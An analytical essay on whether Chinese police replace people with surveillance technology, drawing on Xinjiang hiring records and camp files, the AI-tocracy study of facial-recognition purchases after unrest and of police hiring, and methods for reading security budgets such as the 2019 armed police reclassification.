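About 95 percent of the 90,866 posts were for assistant police, lower-ranking contract staff who work under regular officers. Most were to staff the new "convenience police stations", which offered phone charging and umbrellas as well as round-the-clock policing. The estimate of 7,500 stations comes partly from an unlikely source, an energy-industry article about fitting 7,300 of them with heating or cooling equipment. It works out at about 323 stations for every million residents. (The article in China Brief gives this as the rate per 100,000, which must be a slip.)

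*China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz, 2018), written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, gives a revised count of 100,680 posts advertised in Chen's first year, 86 percent of them for assistant police. This percentage and the earlier one both work out at about 86,000 assistant posts, so the revision seems mainly to have added other kinds of job.

Xinjiang had trouble filling the police posts it advertised. Twelve recruitment drives for assistant police in 2017 filled 63 percent of their places on average, down from 86 percent in a similar sample the year before. If 63 percent was typical, about 54,000 people took these jobs. Radio Free Asia's *China* (2017) provides evidence beyond the job notices, reporting police recruitment in Hotan prefecture after a knife attack that February.

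### Machines that needed people

Xinjiang recruited more security staff as it installed more cameras. By 2016 Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 staff to watch them around the clock, according to Zenz. Investment in information technology and telecommunications across Xinjiang had doubled between 2013 and 2014, when the first jobs watching video appeared. Coverage was complete according to official reports, but Zenz thought they overstated what the technology could do, because the authorities still relied on large numbers of unarmed assistants to monitor video, patrol streets, check identity cards and search mobile phones.

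The equipment often gave these people more to do, because someone still had to stop or visit the individuals it flagged. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned an identity card at a shopping mall checkpoint and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards pulled Zhou aside. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the region's main policing database, works in a similar way. Carrdus explains that officers and their assistants type in much of the information by hand, and that the system then sends alerts identifying people for police to investigate.

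Xinjiang began by hiring Uyghurs to police other Uyghurs, which suggests that its government was not trying to do without people who might refuse orders. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 percent of the new assistant police were Uyghurs. Zenz warns that the sample is not representative, but visitors and local informants also described many Uyghur recruits.

The jobs paid about 4,700 yuan a month, more than most private work open to people without a degree, in a region where other employment was scarce. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2019), the peer-reviewed version of the research, describes the employment itself as a way of keeping order. This gives a ruler one reason to keep hiring people even when machines could do more of the watching.

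Officials also used threats. Several of Zenz's sources said assistants who tried to resign risked being sent to a re-education camp themselves. One assistant policeman described such a threat on a legal advice website.

### Why the wage line hardly moved

Zenz found in his China Brief budget study that, despite so much hiring, the budget line consisting mainly of police wages and benefits contributed little to the increase in 2017. Anyone who looked only at that line might conclude that Xinjiang had bought equipment instead of hiring officers.

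The assistants' pay accounted for only a small part of the 27.9 billion yuan increase in security spending. At 4,700 yuan a month, each assistant earned about 56,400 yuan a year. If all 86,000 posts had been filled for the whole of 2017, pay would have come to about 4.9 billion yuan, or 17 percent of the increase. With 63 percent of the posts filled, it would have been about 3.1 billion yuan. If the average recruit also worked for only half of that year, it would have been about 1.5 billion yuan, or 5 percent of the increase. Insurance and other benefits would have added too little to change this conclusion.

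Buildings require a large payment up front, while low-paid recruits cost relatively little in their first year but continue to cost money afterwards.

Some of the pay may also have come from other budget lines. Assistant police work on contracts outside the formal civil service, and about 30 percent of the spending under the two catch-all headings in the sampled counties went to something other than construction and capital investment. The published breakdowns do not establish that this included contract wages, so this is a guess. But the low pay and unfilled posts are enough to explain why the wage line stayed nearly flat during an enormous hiring drive.

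### Beijing's denials and the independent checks

The official account changed as evidence accumulated. In February 2018 Zhang Wei, China's consul general in Kazakhstan, responded to a report about the camps by saying "we do not have such an idea in China". By August officials were defending vocational centres. In July 2019 Zakir said most of the people in them had returned to society. The State Council Information Office's white paper *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025) presents the Party's rule there as one of progress and achievements.

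Diplomats and journalists on controlled tours saw centres that looked like schools. The South China Morning Post's *China calls Xinjiang camps training centres, but government’s own documents say otherwise* contrasted what they saw with the construction bids, which called for barbed wire, watchtowers and bases for special police.

Chinese officials have repeatedly accused Zenz of fabrication and political bias. Zenz has worked for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation in the United States, so it is reasonable to want the findings checked. But fabrication is an odd charge against the budget study, because its figures came from the government's own accounts. Anyone with those accounts can repeat the sums, though critics can still dispute how Zenz interpreted them.

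Estimates of the number of detainees are more open to criticism. Zenz's first estimate, in China Brief, ranged from several hundred thousand to just over a million. Zenz reached the upper figure by applying the detention rate implied by a leaked police document to all of Xinjiang. The longer paper behind the article also needed corrections within a few months.

The leaked figures covered 892,000 detainees in 68 counties, from which Zenz estimated about one million detainees for the whole region. Grose calls that estimate plausible but impossible to verify, and reports that the BBC, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Agence France-Presse each judged it credible after comparing satellite images with public government documents.

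Police officers from other parts of China also corroborated these records in accounts of their work in Xinjiang, which Grose found on Chinese social media and official websites. The officers were telling colleagues about their service and had no obvious reason to help Beijing's critics. One described a detention centre in Maralbeshi that was built for 1,000 inmates and held 3,695 people suspected of endangering state security, as well as more than 1,000 women. This was a pre-trial detention centre, not a re-education camp, but the account is consistent with the sharp rise in spending on detention.

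The most detailed check came from tens of thousands of files that an anonymous hacker took from police computers in two counties, Konasheher and Tekes. Zenz (2022) analyses them in *The Xinjiang Police Files*. The files include photographs of 2,884 people whom Zenz could confirm as detainees, and spreadsheets covering nearly everyone in Konasheher. Zenz calculates that more than 12 percent of that county's ethnic minority adults were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2018.

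Zenz used the files to trace one tender to a working camp. In 2017 Konasheher sought bids for a "legal system transformation through education school" behind its new detention centre. Satellite images show a walled compound there, with four large buildings of four floors each. An internal staff list assigns police to buildings A to D and to each of their floors. The tender, images and staff list agree on details that would have been hard to guess. The Jamestown Foundation's list dates the bid to 28 July 2017, but satellite images show construction under way by May, so the notice may have appeared after work began.

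Zenz acknowledges that someone could leak forged files to discredit research on Xinjiang, and argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material. Journalists from 13 news organisations also examined the files independently. Der Spiegel, for example, matched a photograph of guards to the detention centre in Tekes. These checks make wholesale forgery very unlikely, though they don't prove that every document is authentic.

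### Who guarded the camps

The police files show how the authorities dealt with the risk that their own guards would be unreliable. The new camp in Konasheher had 54 regular police, 280 assistants and 3,722 detainees, or about one officer or assistant for every 11 detainees. Uyghurs made up 92 percent of the assistants, but 30 of the 54 regular officers, including all six in leading positions, belonged to China's Han majority. Other provinces had supplied 13 of the 54.

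A plan for suppressing disturbances at the camp in Tekes assigns guns only to officers with Han names. Officers with minority names get batons, shields or long forks. The plan does not explain why, but this looks very much like a precaution against guards who might change sides, and it required no automation.

Chen still depended on these people to use force, and Zenz's account of the camps describes no weapon that could fire without a guard. In a May 2017 speech, he told police to shoot dead anyone who tried to escape, and complained that officers in Kizilsu prefecture had been too soft when making arrests. This is the moral hazard that Svolik described. Chen responded by demanding harsher treatment, with handcuffs and blindfolds.

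### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not published a comparable count of Xinjiang's police for 2025 or 2026. As late as December 2023, Carrdus relied on estimates from 2017, when the region had more than twice as many police per head as China overall.

The authorities closed the camps in 2019, but many detainees went to prison instead. A 2025 report that Grose cites estimates that 459,234 people prosecuted between 2017 and 2022 were still in custody. Officers sent to Xinjiang in 2018 were already complaining that there were too few guards for the number of inmates. Such a shortage could lead a government to hire more people or to automate more of the work, and the available records don't show which happened.

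More recent news contains only hints. Caixin's *China Names New Security Chief for Strategic Xinjiang Region* (2026) reported that Wang Gang, an administrator with experience in border trade and energy, became the region's top security official in February 2026. Yang's China Daily article *Officer honored, remembered as local hero* (2026) commemorates Cui Wenliang, the head of a neighbourhood police station in Urumqi, who died on duty in March 2025 after years of community police work. Neighbourhood stations evidently still had staff, but one obituary can't show how many. The police purchases of AI biometric systems that Kondi found also don't show whether the bureaus had kept the assistants they hired in 2017.

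## Facial-recognition contracts, protest and police hiring in China

Researchers need purchase and recruitment records from the same places over several years to find out whether police who buy AI keep hiring people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses such records for most of China. It examines whether local governments buy facial-recognition AI after unrest, whether the technology then prevents more unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them. The article covers police hiring in one paragraph and an appendix table, but this evidence bears most directly on whether machines are replacing people.

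### Finding contracts through the seller

Beraja and fellow economists started with 2,997,105 contracts from a Chinese Ministry of Finance database, which government bodies had issued between 2013 and 2019. They searched these records by seller, whereas ChinaFile and Kondi had filtered such records by keyword. They found 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI in Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese companies, and checked the list by reading the firms' descriptions and product lists. Some specialise in facial recognition, while others are hardware makers such as Hikvision or AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu.

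A contract won by one of these firms counted as a public security contract if it belonged to a national surveillance programme or the buyer had a security role. Such buyers included police departments, border and national security units, and offices for "stability maintenance" or "smart city" management. This left 28,023 contracts, a little under 1 percent of the total. In one of them, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

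The main analysis excludes contracts with central and provincial governments because it compares prefectures, the administrative level between province and county. This removes almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang.

To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of leader, and threats, such as to boycott something. Censorship could distort these counts, but Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and counts based on Radio Free Asia were very similar.

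The article's stated total number of events does not match its summary table. The table gives an average of 2.419 events per prefecture per quarter over 8,167 observations, or about 19,800 events, more than twice the stated total. There may be a simple explanation, and the data are public, but the raw counts are best treated as approximate.

### Purchases after unrest

For prefecture *i* in quarter *t*, the first regression is

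AI(*i*, *t* + 1) = *β* Unrest(*i*, *t*) + *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*)*X*(*i*) + *ε*(*i*, *t*).

The left side is the amount of facial-recognition AI that the prefecture's security agencies bought in the following quarter. *γ*(*i*) accounts for anything permanently different about the prefecture, such as an unusually large police force, and *α*(*t*) accounts for anything that changed across the whole country, such as a national campaign. *X*(*i*) stands for local characteristics such as income and population, whose influence can vary from quarter to quarter, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest, *β*, measures how much more a prefecture bought after a turbulent quarter than its usual purchasing and the national trend would predict.

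Beraja and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in AI procurement. One standard deviation was about 3.5 contracts for procurement and 18.5 events for unrest, which was far above the average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter because unrest was concentrated in a few places. The response was therefore modest, at about 0.7 of an extra contract for every 18 or 19 extra events.

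Purchases were slightly higher before unrest, rose most in the quarter after it and then fell back. This timing may help show a buyer's motive. Orders for surveillance cameras also rose, by more than 0.4 standard deviations.

Unrest and AI purchases in a prefecture might also share a cause. Suppose a new mayor demolishes old neighbourhoods to build a "smart city". Residents protest, and the police buy facial-recognition software for the new streets. The protests would coincide with the purchase without causing it.

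To test whether unrest led to the purchases, the economists needed something that changed the amount of unrest without otherwise affecting what the police bought. They used the weather, which can make protest easier or harder but which officials cannot control. They started with 18 weather measures and their combinations, and used a statistical method called LASSO to discard those that added little to the prediction of unrest. They also let the weather matter more on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, since on other days few people were likely to protest whatever the weather. The unrest that weather predicted was followed by more purchases, and the estimates were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

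Those estimates are probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and the result depends on the split. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.241, and the published estimate was larger than about 87 of the 100. The median is close to the 0.20 they found without using the weather.

Bad weather might also affect purchases directly, for example if a storm damaged cameras and the police replaced them. The working-paper version, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues 2022), included hail and thunder among its predictors, although it called the protest-friendly conditions "fine weather". If storm damage were driving purchases, weather alone should predict them, but it did not when the economists left out unrest elsewhere. The working paper's weather-based estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning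 that if unrest had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least that large up to one time in ten. In the published version they are significant at the 1 percent level.

A separate study of procurement in four provinces, Beijing and Tianjin, using protest data from social media posts, also found that local governments tended to spend more on digital surveillance after a large number of protests. The protesters' demands made no significant difference, but violent protests led to significantly more spending.

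### Whether the contracts were for surveillance

The political scientist who conducted that study objects to how *AI-tocracy* defines a public security contract. Many, perhaps most, of the contracts that police departments and similar agencies sign are unrelated to surveillance and are for office supplies, hiring assistants or work on buildings.

Beraja and colleagues only included contracts whose seller was a facial-recognition firm. This should exclude nearly all the stationery and roof repairs that they would have included if they had selected contracts by buyer alone. Firms that won their first public security contract after unrest later produced more surveillance software for governments, so at least some of the contracts were probably for surveillance.

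The objection still applies to companies that sell many products. Hikvision makes ordinary cameras and door-entry systems, and an order for either could count as an AI contract. Beraja and colleagues recognised that some contracts with government headquarters might only provide security for the building. They rechecked their results on software production without the ambiguous cases, but did not do the same for their results on unrest or police hiring.

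Selecting contracts by seller can also miss facial-recognition purchases, because many surveillance contracts go to middlemen. If a telecommunications company won a contract and supplied another firm's facial-recognition software, matching the winner's name against a list of AI firms would miss the purchase. Scattered errors of both kinds would tend to hide a real link between AI and police hiring. Errors could create a false link only if they followed a pattern, for example if departments renovating their offices also stopped recruiting.

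In the two years after its first contract of this kind, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly half of them for commercial customers. It was also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than a firm whose first contract came from a bank, school or other agency without a security role. Security agencies may therefore be helping to pay for better products that they and foreign governments can buy later.

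### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Prefectures with more unrest bought more AI, so simply comparing heavy buyers with light ones could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether protest-friendly weather had less effect in places that already owned more AI. Their estimate of the effect of one standard deviation of such weather on unrest is

0.918 − 0.227*S*,

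where *S* is the prefecture's existing stock of security AI, in standard deviations above the average. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.918. With one standard deviation more AI it is 0.691, a quarter less.

That reduction is significant only at the 10 percent level, although it reaches the 5 percent level when the economists account for population. It also depends on the method, since the same amount of AI cut the effect by half in the working paper. The reduction is about a third for protests alone, and most of the estimates for demands and threats are not significant at all.

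When prefectures bought AI and cameras together, the reduction in the weather's effect on unrest was larger and more clearly significant. Beraja and colleagues say the effect fell by half, but the coefficients imply a fall of 62 percent. In average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, probably because places prone to unrest had bought more equipment.

Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that recognising people in the pictures matters more than recording them.

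The economists also tested AI that hospitals, banks and schools had bought. If well-run local governments both bought more technology and had less unrest, this AI should appear to reduce unrest too. The estimated reduction was only 0.044 and not statistically significant. This supports their interpretation, but not very strongly, because the estimate for security AI, 0.227, is so imprecise that the difference between the two could be due to chance.

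Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their results make it likely that unrest leads to purchases of facial-recognition technology, but it is somewhat less certain that these purchases prevent unrest.

### Police hiring after the purchase

The hiring data come from OffCN Education Technology, a private company that lists public-sector jobs. The listings contained about 15,500 different police positions. Beraja and colleagues sorted the 2,000 most common by hand into field jobs, such as street policing, and office jobs, and sorted the rest by keyword. Between 2013 and 2019, the average local police department hired 32 people a year, 14 of them for office jobs.

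The economists compared each prefecture's police hiring with the number of AI contracts its security agencies had signed the year before. As in the first regression, they controlled for permanent differences between prefectures, nationwide changes and local government revenue. They also capped the number of contracts so that a few very heavy buyers could not dominate the result.

An increase of one standard deviation in AI contracts was followed by a fall of 0.072 standard deviations in police hires and a rise of 4.7 percentage points in the share of desk jobs among new recruits. After a further adjustment for population, the fall in hiring was the same and the rise in the desk-job share was 4.4 points.

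These coefficients are easier to understand as numbers of people. The average prefecture hired about 59 police a year, with a standard deviation of 85, so 0.072 standard deviations is about six recruits. If 44 percent of recruits normally went to desk jobs, as in the average department, the change would look like this:

| New police in a year | Average prefecture | With one standard deviation more AI contracts |
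|---|---|---|
| Desk jobs | 26 | 26 |
| Field jobs | 33 | 27 |
| Total | 59 | 53 |

This is only a rough illustration, since it combines averages for departments and prefectures, but it suggests that police kept hiring the same number of people for desk jobs and hired nearly a fifth fewer for street work. That makes sense if software does some of the searching for people and office staff have to deal with the results.

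The evidence for the fall in hiring is weak. The coefficient of −0.072 has a standard error of 0.039, so it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from about 13 fewer recruits to no change. Unlike those in the article's main tables, the standard errors also treat different years in the same prefecture as independent, and correcting this might weaken the result further. The evidence for the shift towards desk jobs is stronger, with a result significant at the 5 percent level.

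The economists did not use the weather to isolate the causal effect here, so other explanations remain possible. A police department might respond to unrest by filling forty vacancies and buying AI in the same year. It would hire fewer people the next year because it had few vacancies left, and the software would appear to have replaced new hires.

More seriously, the listings seem to omit most assistant police. They average 59 hires a year in each of 344 prefectures, or about 20,000 nationwide. Even allowing for unfilled posts, Xinjiang's 2016–17 hiring drive, which was almost entirely for assistants, took on nearly three times that many people in a year.

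These data leave out assistants, so a department that recruited six fewer regular officers and sixty more assistants would appear to have saved labour. Some departments also hire assistants through procurement contracts, and a website that lists vacancies might not show those jobs. Until someone repeats the analysis with assistants included, it can show only that departments recruited fewer regular officers after buying AI, not that they employed fewer people to police the streets.

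The figures also count recruits but not officers who left, so they don't show whether a department is growing or shrinking. For example, a department that hires 53 people is still growing if it loses 40.

Beraja and colleagues became more cautious about this result. In the working paper, they wrote that facial-recognition AI "replaces labor, in particular the low skilled type". In the published article, they reported the same coefficients but concluded only that security agencies adjust the make-up of their staff as they deploy AI.

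### Why saved labour leaves the power to refuse

Suppose the hiring result is right and a city has 200 patrol officers who spend much of their time looking for wanted people. Facial recognition takes over some of this work, so the city does not replace 30 officers who retire. When a crowd fills the main square, the police chief orders the remaining 170 to clear it. Any of them can refuse, and cameras cannot clear a square, so the chief now depends more on each officer.

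The hiring data are therefore consistent with routine modernisation. A machine could remove officers' power to refuse orders only if it could do their job of controlling a crowd, and facial recognition is only a sensing system. The study also separates field jobs from office jobs without distinguishing riot police from ordinary patrols. A fall in riot police recruitment, together with purchases of machines that could disperse a crowd, would be much more worrying than a fall in patrol hiring after a software contract.

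Having fewer street officers could, however, make refusal to obey orders less of a danger to a ruler, who would have fewer people to keep loyal and could afford to pay them better and choose them more carefully. The danger could be smaller still if software also stops crowds from forming, as Moscow's metro cameras may do. But hiring would also fall if a city only wanted to save money, so hiring figures alone are not enough to establish the motive.

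Surveillance may also create work for the people who use force. Xu (2020), in the American Journal of Political Science, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times to estimate the systems' effects. Surveillance raised local governments' spending on public security and led to more arrests of political activists, while spending on public services fell. A police department could recruit fewer patrol officers and still make more arrests, each of which would need officers willing to carry it out.

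### Machines that watch the police

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, argues that studies of whether surveillance suppresses protest in China have disagreed partly because they treated surveillance as a single technology. The paper distinguishes visible cameras, which lead people to restrain themselves or change where they go, from algorithms that identify people so that the authorities can intervene. This distinction could explain why *AI-tocracy* found no measurable effect from cameras alone.

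Another project directly addresses whether a government can rely on its own staff. According to Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026), Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown, and colleagues collected 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts for surveillance of the public and of the government's own frontline workers, who are monitored with tools such as GPS tracking to stop them from shirking. Zhang calls the combination a "Two-Layer Panopticon" and argues that each layer can reduce protest on its own.

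The GPS contracts address shirking, a much milder form of moral hazard than mutiny, without replacing any officers. An officer with a tracker can still openly refuse to enter the square, but will find it harder to stay away and claim to have been there. A government that pays to track its frontline staff presumably expects to keep needing them.

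## Reading security budgets by comparing wages with equipment

A police department's wage bill, unlike recruitment notices, covers everyone on the payroll, and the accounts often list it near equipment spending. An analyst can therefore check whether spending on people falls as spending on machines rises. A tender can't show this because it describes only one purchase.

### The equipment-to-wages ratio

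The simplest measure divides one kind of spending by the other:

*R* = (*E* + *S*) / *W*

*E* is a year's spending on equipment, *S* on software and *W* on wages and benefits. If *R* is 0.10, the department spends ten yuan on machines for every hundred it spends on staff.

A rising ratio of equipment spending to wages doesn't by itself mean that machines are replacing anyone, since it also rises when a department keeps all its officers and buys them better radios. An analyst also has to look at the two amounts separately. The ratio doesn't distinguish a clerk's salary from a riot officer's, or a camera from a tear-gas launcher.

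Suppose an imaginary police department publishes accounts for year 1 and year 5. The figures below are invented and in millions of yuan.

| | Equipment and software | Wages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Year 5, as reported | 360 | 900 | 0.40 |
| Without the new headquarters | 210 | 900 | 0.23 |
| With contract guards added to wages | 210 | 1,100 | 0.19 |
| At year 1 pay rates | 210 | 1,000 | 0.21 |

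On the reported figures, the department cut its wage bill by a tenth and its ratio of equipment spending to wages quadrupled. But the equipment figure includes 150 million yuan for a new headquarters, because the accounts group buildings with machines. The wage figure leaves out 200 million yuan paid to a security company for guards, which the accounts list as a service. Pay rates also rose by 10 percent, so the 1,100 million yuan spent on staff and guards in year 5 paid for as many people as 1,000 million had in year 1. After these corrections, the department's spending on machines doubled, while the number of people it paid for stayed the same.

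Construction and outsourcing both made the ratio look too high. Pay inflation makes it look too low, because it raises the wage bill even if nobody joins, and so can hide a fall in staff. Falling camera prices can also hide an increase in equipment, because a department can buy more cameras without spending more.

### Trying the ratio on real accounts

The Fengze Branch of the Quanzhou Public Security Bureau reported 478 staff in its final accounts for 2019 (*2019年度泉州市公安局丰泽分局部门决算*). It spent 115.4 million yuan on wages and benefits and 7.8 million on capital items such as equipment, a capital-to-wage ratio of about 0.07. Including another 6.5 million, listed separately as capital construction, would nearly double the ratio to 0.12. This breakdown covers only 153.7 million of the 229 million yuan that the branch spent, because the rest came from outside the main government budget.

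Construction spending is sometimes easy to exclude. For example, China's Ministry of Finance (2023) publishes a separate table for the central government's capital construction, which has a section for public security.

Rented technology is harder to find. The Shenzhen Public Security Bureau's 2025 budget, *2025年深圳市公安局部门预算*, lists planned purchases worth 639 million yuan, of which 92 percent were services. One service project, budgeted at 31.9 million yuan, includes a facial-recognition engine that an analyst who counted only goods would miss. A 598,000-yuan platform for directing police drones is listed under "small e-government projects".

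The same budget puts the pay of assistant police on "duty" work under the same heading as that of regular officers, but pays other auxiliaries from project funds. *2022年度深圳市公安局轨道交通分局部门决算* lists 747 established staff at the Shenzhen Public Security Bureau's Rail Transit Branch in 2022 and no temporary staff paid from the wage line. Yet the 2025 budget gives that branch 60.4 million yuan for temporary staff, some of whom help patrol the metro and catch pickpockets. Including this money would raise the branch's 458 million yuan staff line by 13 percent. This makes it more plausible that some of the pay for Xinjiang's assistants in 2017 also came from outside the wage line.

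One person's pay can come from several budget lines. In *吴忠市公安局红寺堡区分局2023年度辅警工作保障经费项目绩效自评报告*, the Hongsibu Branch of the Wuzhong Public Security Bureau describes a project that paid for the uniforms and performance-related pay of 248 assistant police. The 1.73 million yuan comes to about 7,000 yuan each for the year, so their basic pay must have come from another line. Governments also spend money on staff without paying it as wages. The South China Morning Post's *Central government public security budget grows 9pc* reports that most of Beijing's 2013 increase in central security spending was to go on meals, equipment and apartment buildings.

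The ratio is useless for some departments. In its 2025 accounts, *新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅2025年度部门决算公开说明*, the Xinjiang Public Security Department put 98.3 percent of its 1.43 billion yuan of government-funded spending under "other public security spending", which covers drug cases, traffic policing, uniforms and staff, among other things. The department itemises only 9 million yuan of staff costs and withholds all its procurement figures. Dividing by 9 million would produce an enormous ratio that reflected only how the department reported its spending.

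### What three decades of national figures show

China's national totals for security spending are less detailed, with a breakdown by agency but not by pay and equipment. In *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity*, Greitens (2017) analysed the totals for 1992 to 2012 and found that security's share of national spending was not growing.

Official figures up to 2022 continue that pattern. Internal security spending rose from 711.2 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but its share of all government spending went from 5.6 to 5.5 percent because the whole budget also roughly doubled. The rise in spending is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders became much more preoccupied with security, although other agencies may have taken on security work that they pay for from their own budgets.

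Spending shifted toward the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the regular police. Its funding rose from 361 billion yuan in 2012 to 832.7 billion in 2022, and its share of internal security spending rose from 50 to 57 percent. Local governments paid 86 percent of the total by 2022, up from 83 percent. In Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, spending per person was 2.8 times the average elsewhere in 2012 and more than three times in 2022.

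Greitens argues that high spending does not necessarily mean a strong capacity for coercion, which also depends on how a government spends the money and how serious the threats are. If a province doubles its police budget while unrest triples, its police may be less able to cope than before. Greitens found that some places struggled more than others to fund their security forces, and that threats might be particularly acute in some of those same places.

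Tight local budgets also give police an ordinary reason to automate. By 2025 prosecutors were campaigning against profit-seeking law enforcement, amid concern that local police were inflating fines and illegally confiscating property to make up for lost revenue. A department that short of money might replace patrols with cameras to save money, even if it had no doubts about its officers' loyalty.

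### A 40 percent fall in the armed police budget

An analyst studying loyalty would most want to follow the budget of the People's Armed Police. The army has been reluctant to suppress domestic unrest since its bloody role in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and this paramilitary force took over the job.

Its recorded budget fell 40 percent, from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. China was buying large amounts of surveillance technology at the time, so the drop could look like machines replacing armed men on a huge scale.

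A method from Zenz's *Corralling the People's Armed Police* (China Brief, 2018) can convert the drop into a number of people. Zenz estimated that each member cost the state about 80,000 yuan a year and assumed that 70 percent of the budget went on staff. With those figures, the 2016 budget of 178 billion yuan could support 1.55 million people, close to outside estimates of 1.5 million. By the same calculation, an 82 billion yuan cut would remove more than 700,000 people in one year, about half the force, which would be hard to hide.

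The official table contradicts the idea of a cut, because it puts 2019 spending at 118.7 percent of the 2018 level. Spending of 123.6 billion yuan in 2019 therefore implies a 2018 base of about 104 billion, not 205.6 billion. The ministry had apparently taken about 101 billion yuan out of the 2018 figure before it calculated the growth rate.

A note to a different table makes this more likely. In *Budgeted Expenditure in the 2019 Central General Public Budget* (2019), China's Ministry of Finance explains that it adjusted the 2018 figures to match changes in the budget categories. The note doesn't cover the table with the armed police figures, so it shows that the ministry made such adjustments that year but doesn't prove that it made this one.

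The figures need adjusting for a reorganisation. Border-defence troops and the units that guard officials moved to the Ministry of Public Security, whose share of security spending jumped as the armed police share fell. Firefighting and forestry units joined a new Ministry of Emergency Management, whose budget lies outside the security total. Counting spending in the new ministry's field would offset about half of the 82 billion yuan drop.

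Some of these people appear in the accounts of their new employers. *应急管理部消防救援局2019年度部门预算* (2019), the budget of China's Fire and Rescue Bureau, records that the firefighters left military service together in October 2018. The bureau planned to spend 26.8 billion yuan of government funding in 2019, 91 percent of it under "disaster prevention and emergency management". The Shanghai Finance Bureau listed 2.68 billion yuan under the same heading in its 2019 accounts and left the comparison with the previous year blank, presumably because the heading was new. In Fengze, the police branch's running costs rose by 16.6 percent in 2019, partly because it had begun paying former border-defence staff.

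These pieces don't add up to exactly 82 billion yuan, but they make reclassification a far better explanation than mass dismissal. The armed police budget then grew again, to 145.5 billion yuan in 2022.

The reform was partly about loyalty. Zenz writes that Beijing had long worried about local officials using the armed police for their own purposes. In 2012 Bo Xilai, the Party chief of Chongqing, had deployed them against the city's police chief. The army's Central Military Commission had shared command of the force with the civilian government, but in December 2017 it took sole control. China's leaders responded to doubts about who commanded the force by changing its chain of command while keeping its personnel.

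### Checks before calling a fall a cut

The armed police case suggests several checks, and other accounts show why each is necessary.

1. **Recalculate the growth rate.** If it doesn't match the two published totals, someone has probably changed what the line covers. Fengze's line for general police administration rose from about 0.35 million to 7.85 million yuan in 2019 because of a change in categories. (The accounts give the growth as 21.64 percent, evidently a slip for 2,164 percent.)
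2. **Look for the staff in other budgets.** Pension contributions are normally a good guide to staff numbers, and those of Xinjiang's police department fell by 90 percent in 2025. But the government had abolished a highway police unit, transferred its staff and given its roads to local police.
3. **Compare like with like.** Central government security spending is only about a seventh of the national total, so mixing the two creates an imaginary collapse. Budgets can also mislead when final accounts aren't out yet. Shenzhen's police budget for 2025 was 25.5 percent below the previous year's opening budget, partly because some technology projects weren't in it yet.
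4. **Find out what the missing people did.** In 2016 firefighting made up 85 percent of Urumqi's own spending on the armed police and 98.2 percent of Kashgar's. Even a real cut to those budgets could have left the number of armed men almost unchanged.
5. **Check whether the purchasing records moved too.** During their transfer, the firefighters had no organisation code and couldn't use the government's procurement management system. They temporarily kept their old purchasing arrangements, so a search under their new name could have made it look as if they had stopped buying.

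Even a real cut in wage spending would suggest that machines are replacing personnel only if it fell on line units while the state was buying equipment that could do their work.

### Spending outside the official total

Security spending can also disappear from view without any reorganisation, because the official total has never included all of it.

Analysts disagree about whether the total includes the Ministry of State Security, which works both at home and abroad. Some treat its budget as unknown and outside the total. Zenz argues that the total includes its domestic operations, and found 696 million yuan for state security in Xinjiang's 2016 accounts. The construction table from China's Ministry of Finance supports Zenz on at least one kind of spending, since state security makes up 31 percent of the table's public security section. State Security's foreign work could still be budgeted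 elsewhere.

Emergency management is a clearer omission. Including the 68.5 billion yuan it received in 2022 would have raised that year's security total by almost 5 percent. Much of this money pays for fighting fires and floods, but the ministry is also partly responsible for keeping order in emergencies. The total also excludes the Party commissions that direct the police and courts.

The security total includes only part of China's spending on censorship. Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from 85 budget documents that China spent $6.6 billion on internet censorship in 2020. Only about $1.6 billion of this was for the Party's cyberspace offices. The other $5 billion was police spending on information technology, which is already in the security total, so adding the full estimate would count most of it twice.

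Large sums with "security" in the name can be misleading too. China has recently issued special bonds worth 700 to 800 billion yuan a year for "major national strategies" and "security capacity-building". Counting all of this as security spending would raise the official security total by about half, but the latest round seems to have gone mostly to railways, highways, airports and other infrastructure.

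Regional totals omit central government spending. Xinjiang spent only 1.5 billion yuan of its own money on the armed police in 2016, while Zenz estimates that the central government spent another 10 to 20 billion on the force there. The estimate depends on a guess that the region had between 80,000 and 160,000 internal security troops. If the central government spent 20 billion, the omitted amount was about two-thirds of Xinjiang's recorded security spending of 30.1 billion yuan, and most of it probably went to personnel.

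The public has questioned the total for the opposite reason. China Media Project's *Making Sense of China's Public Safety Spending* (2012) quotes Xie Wen, a former head of Yahoo! China, who asked how public transport and health could count as public safety.

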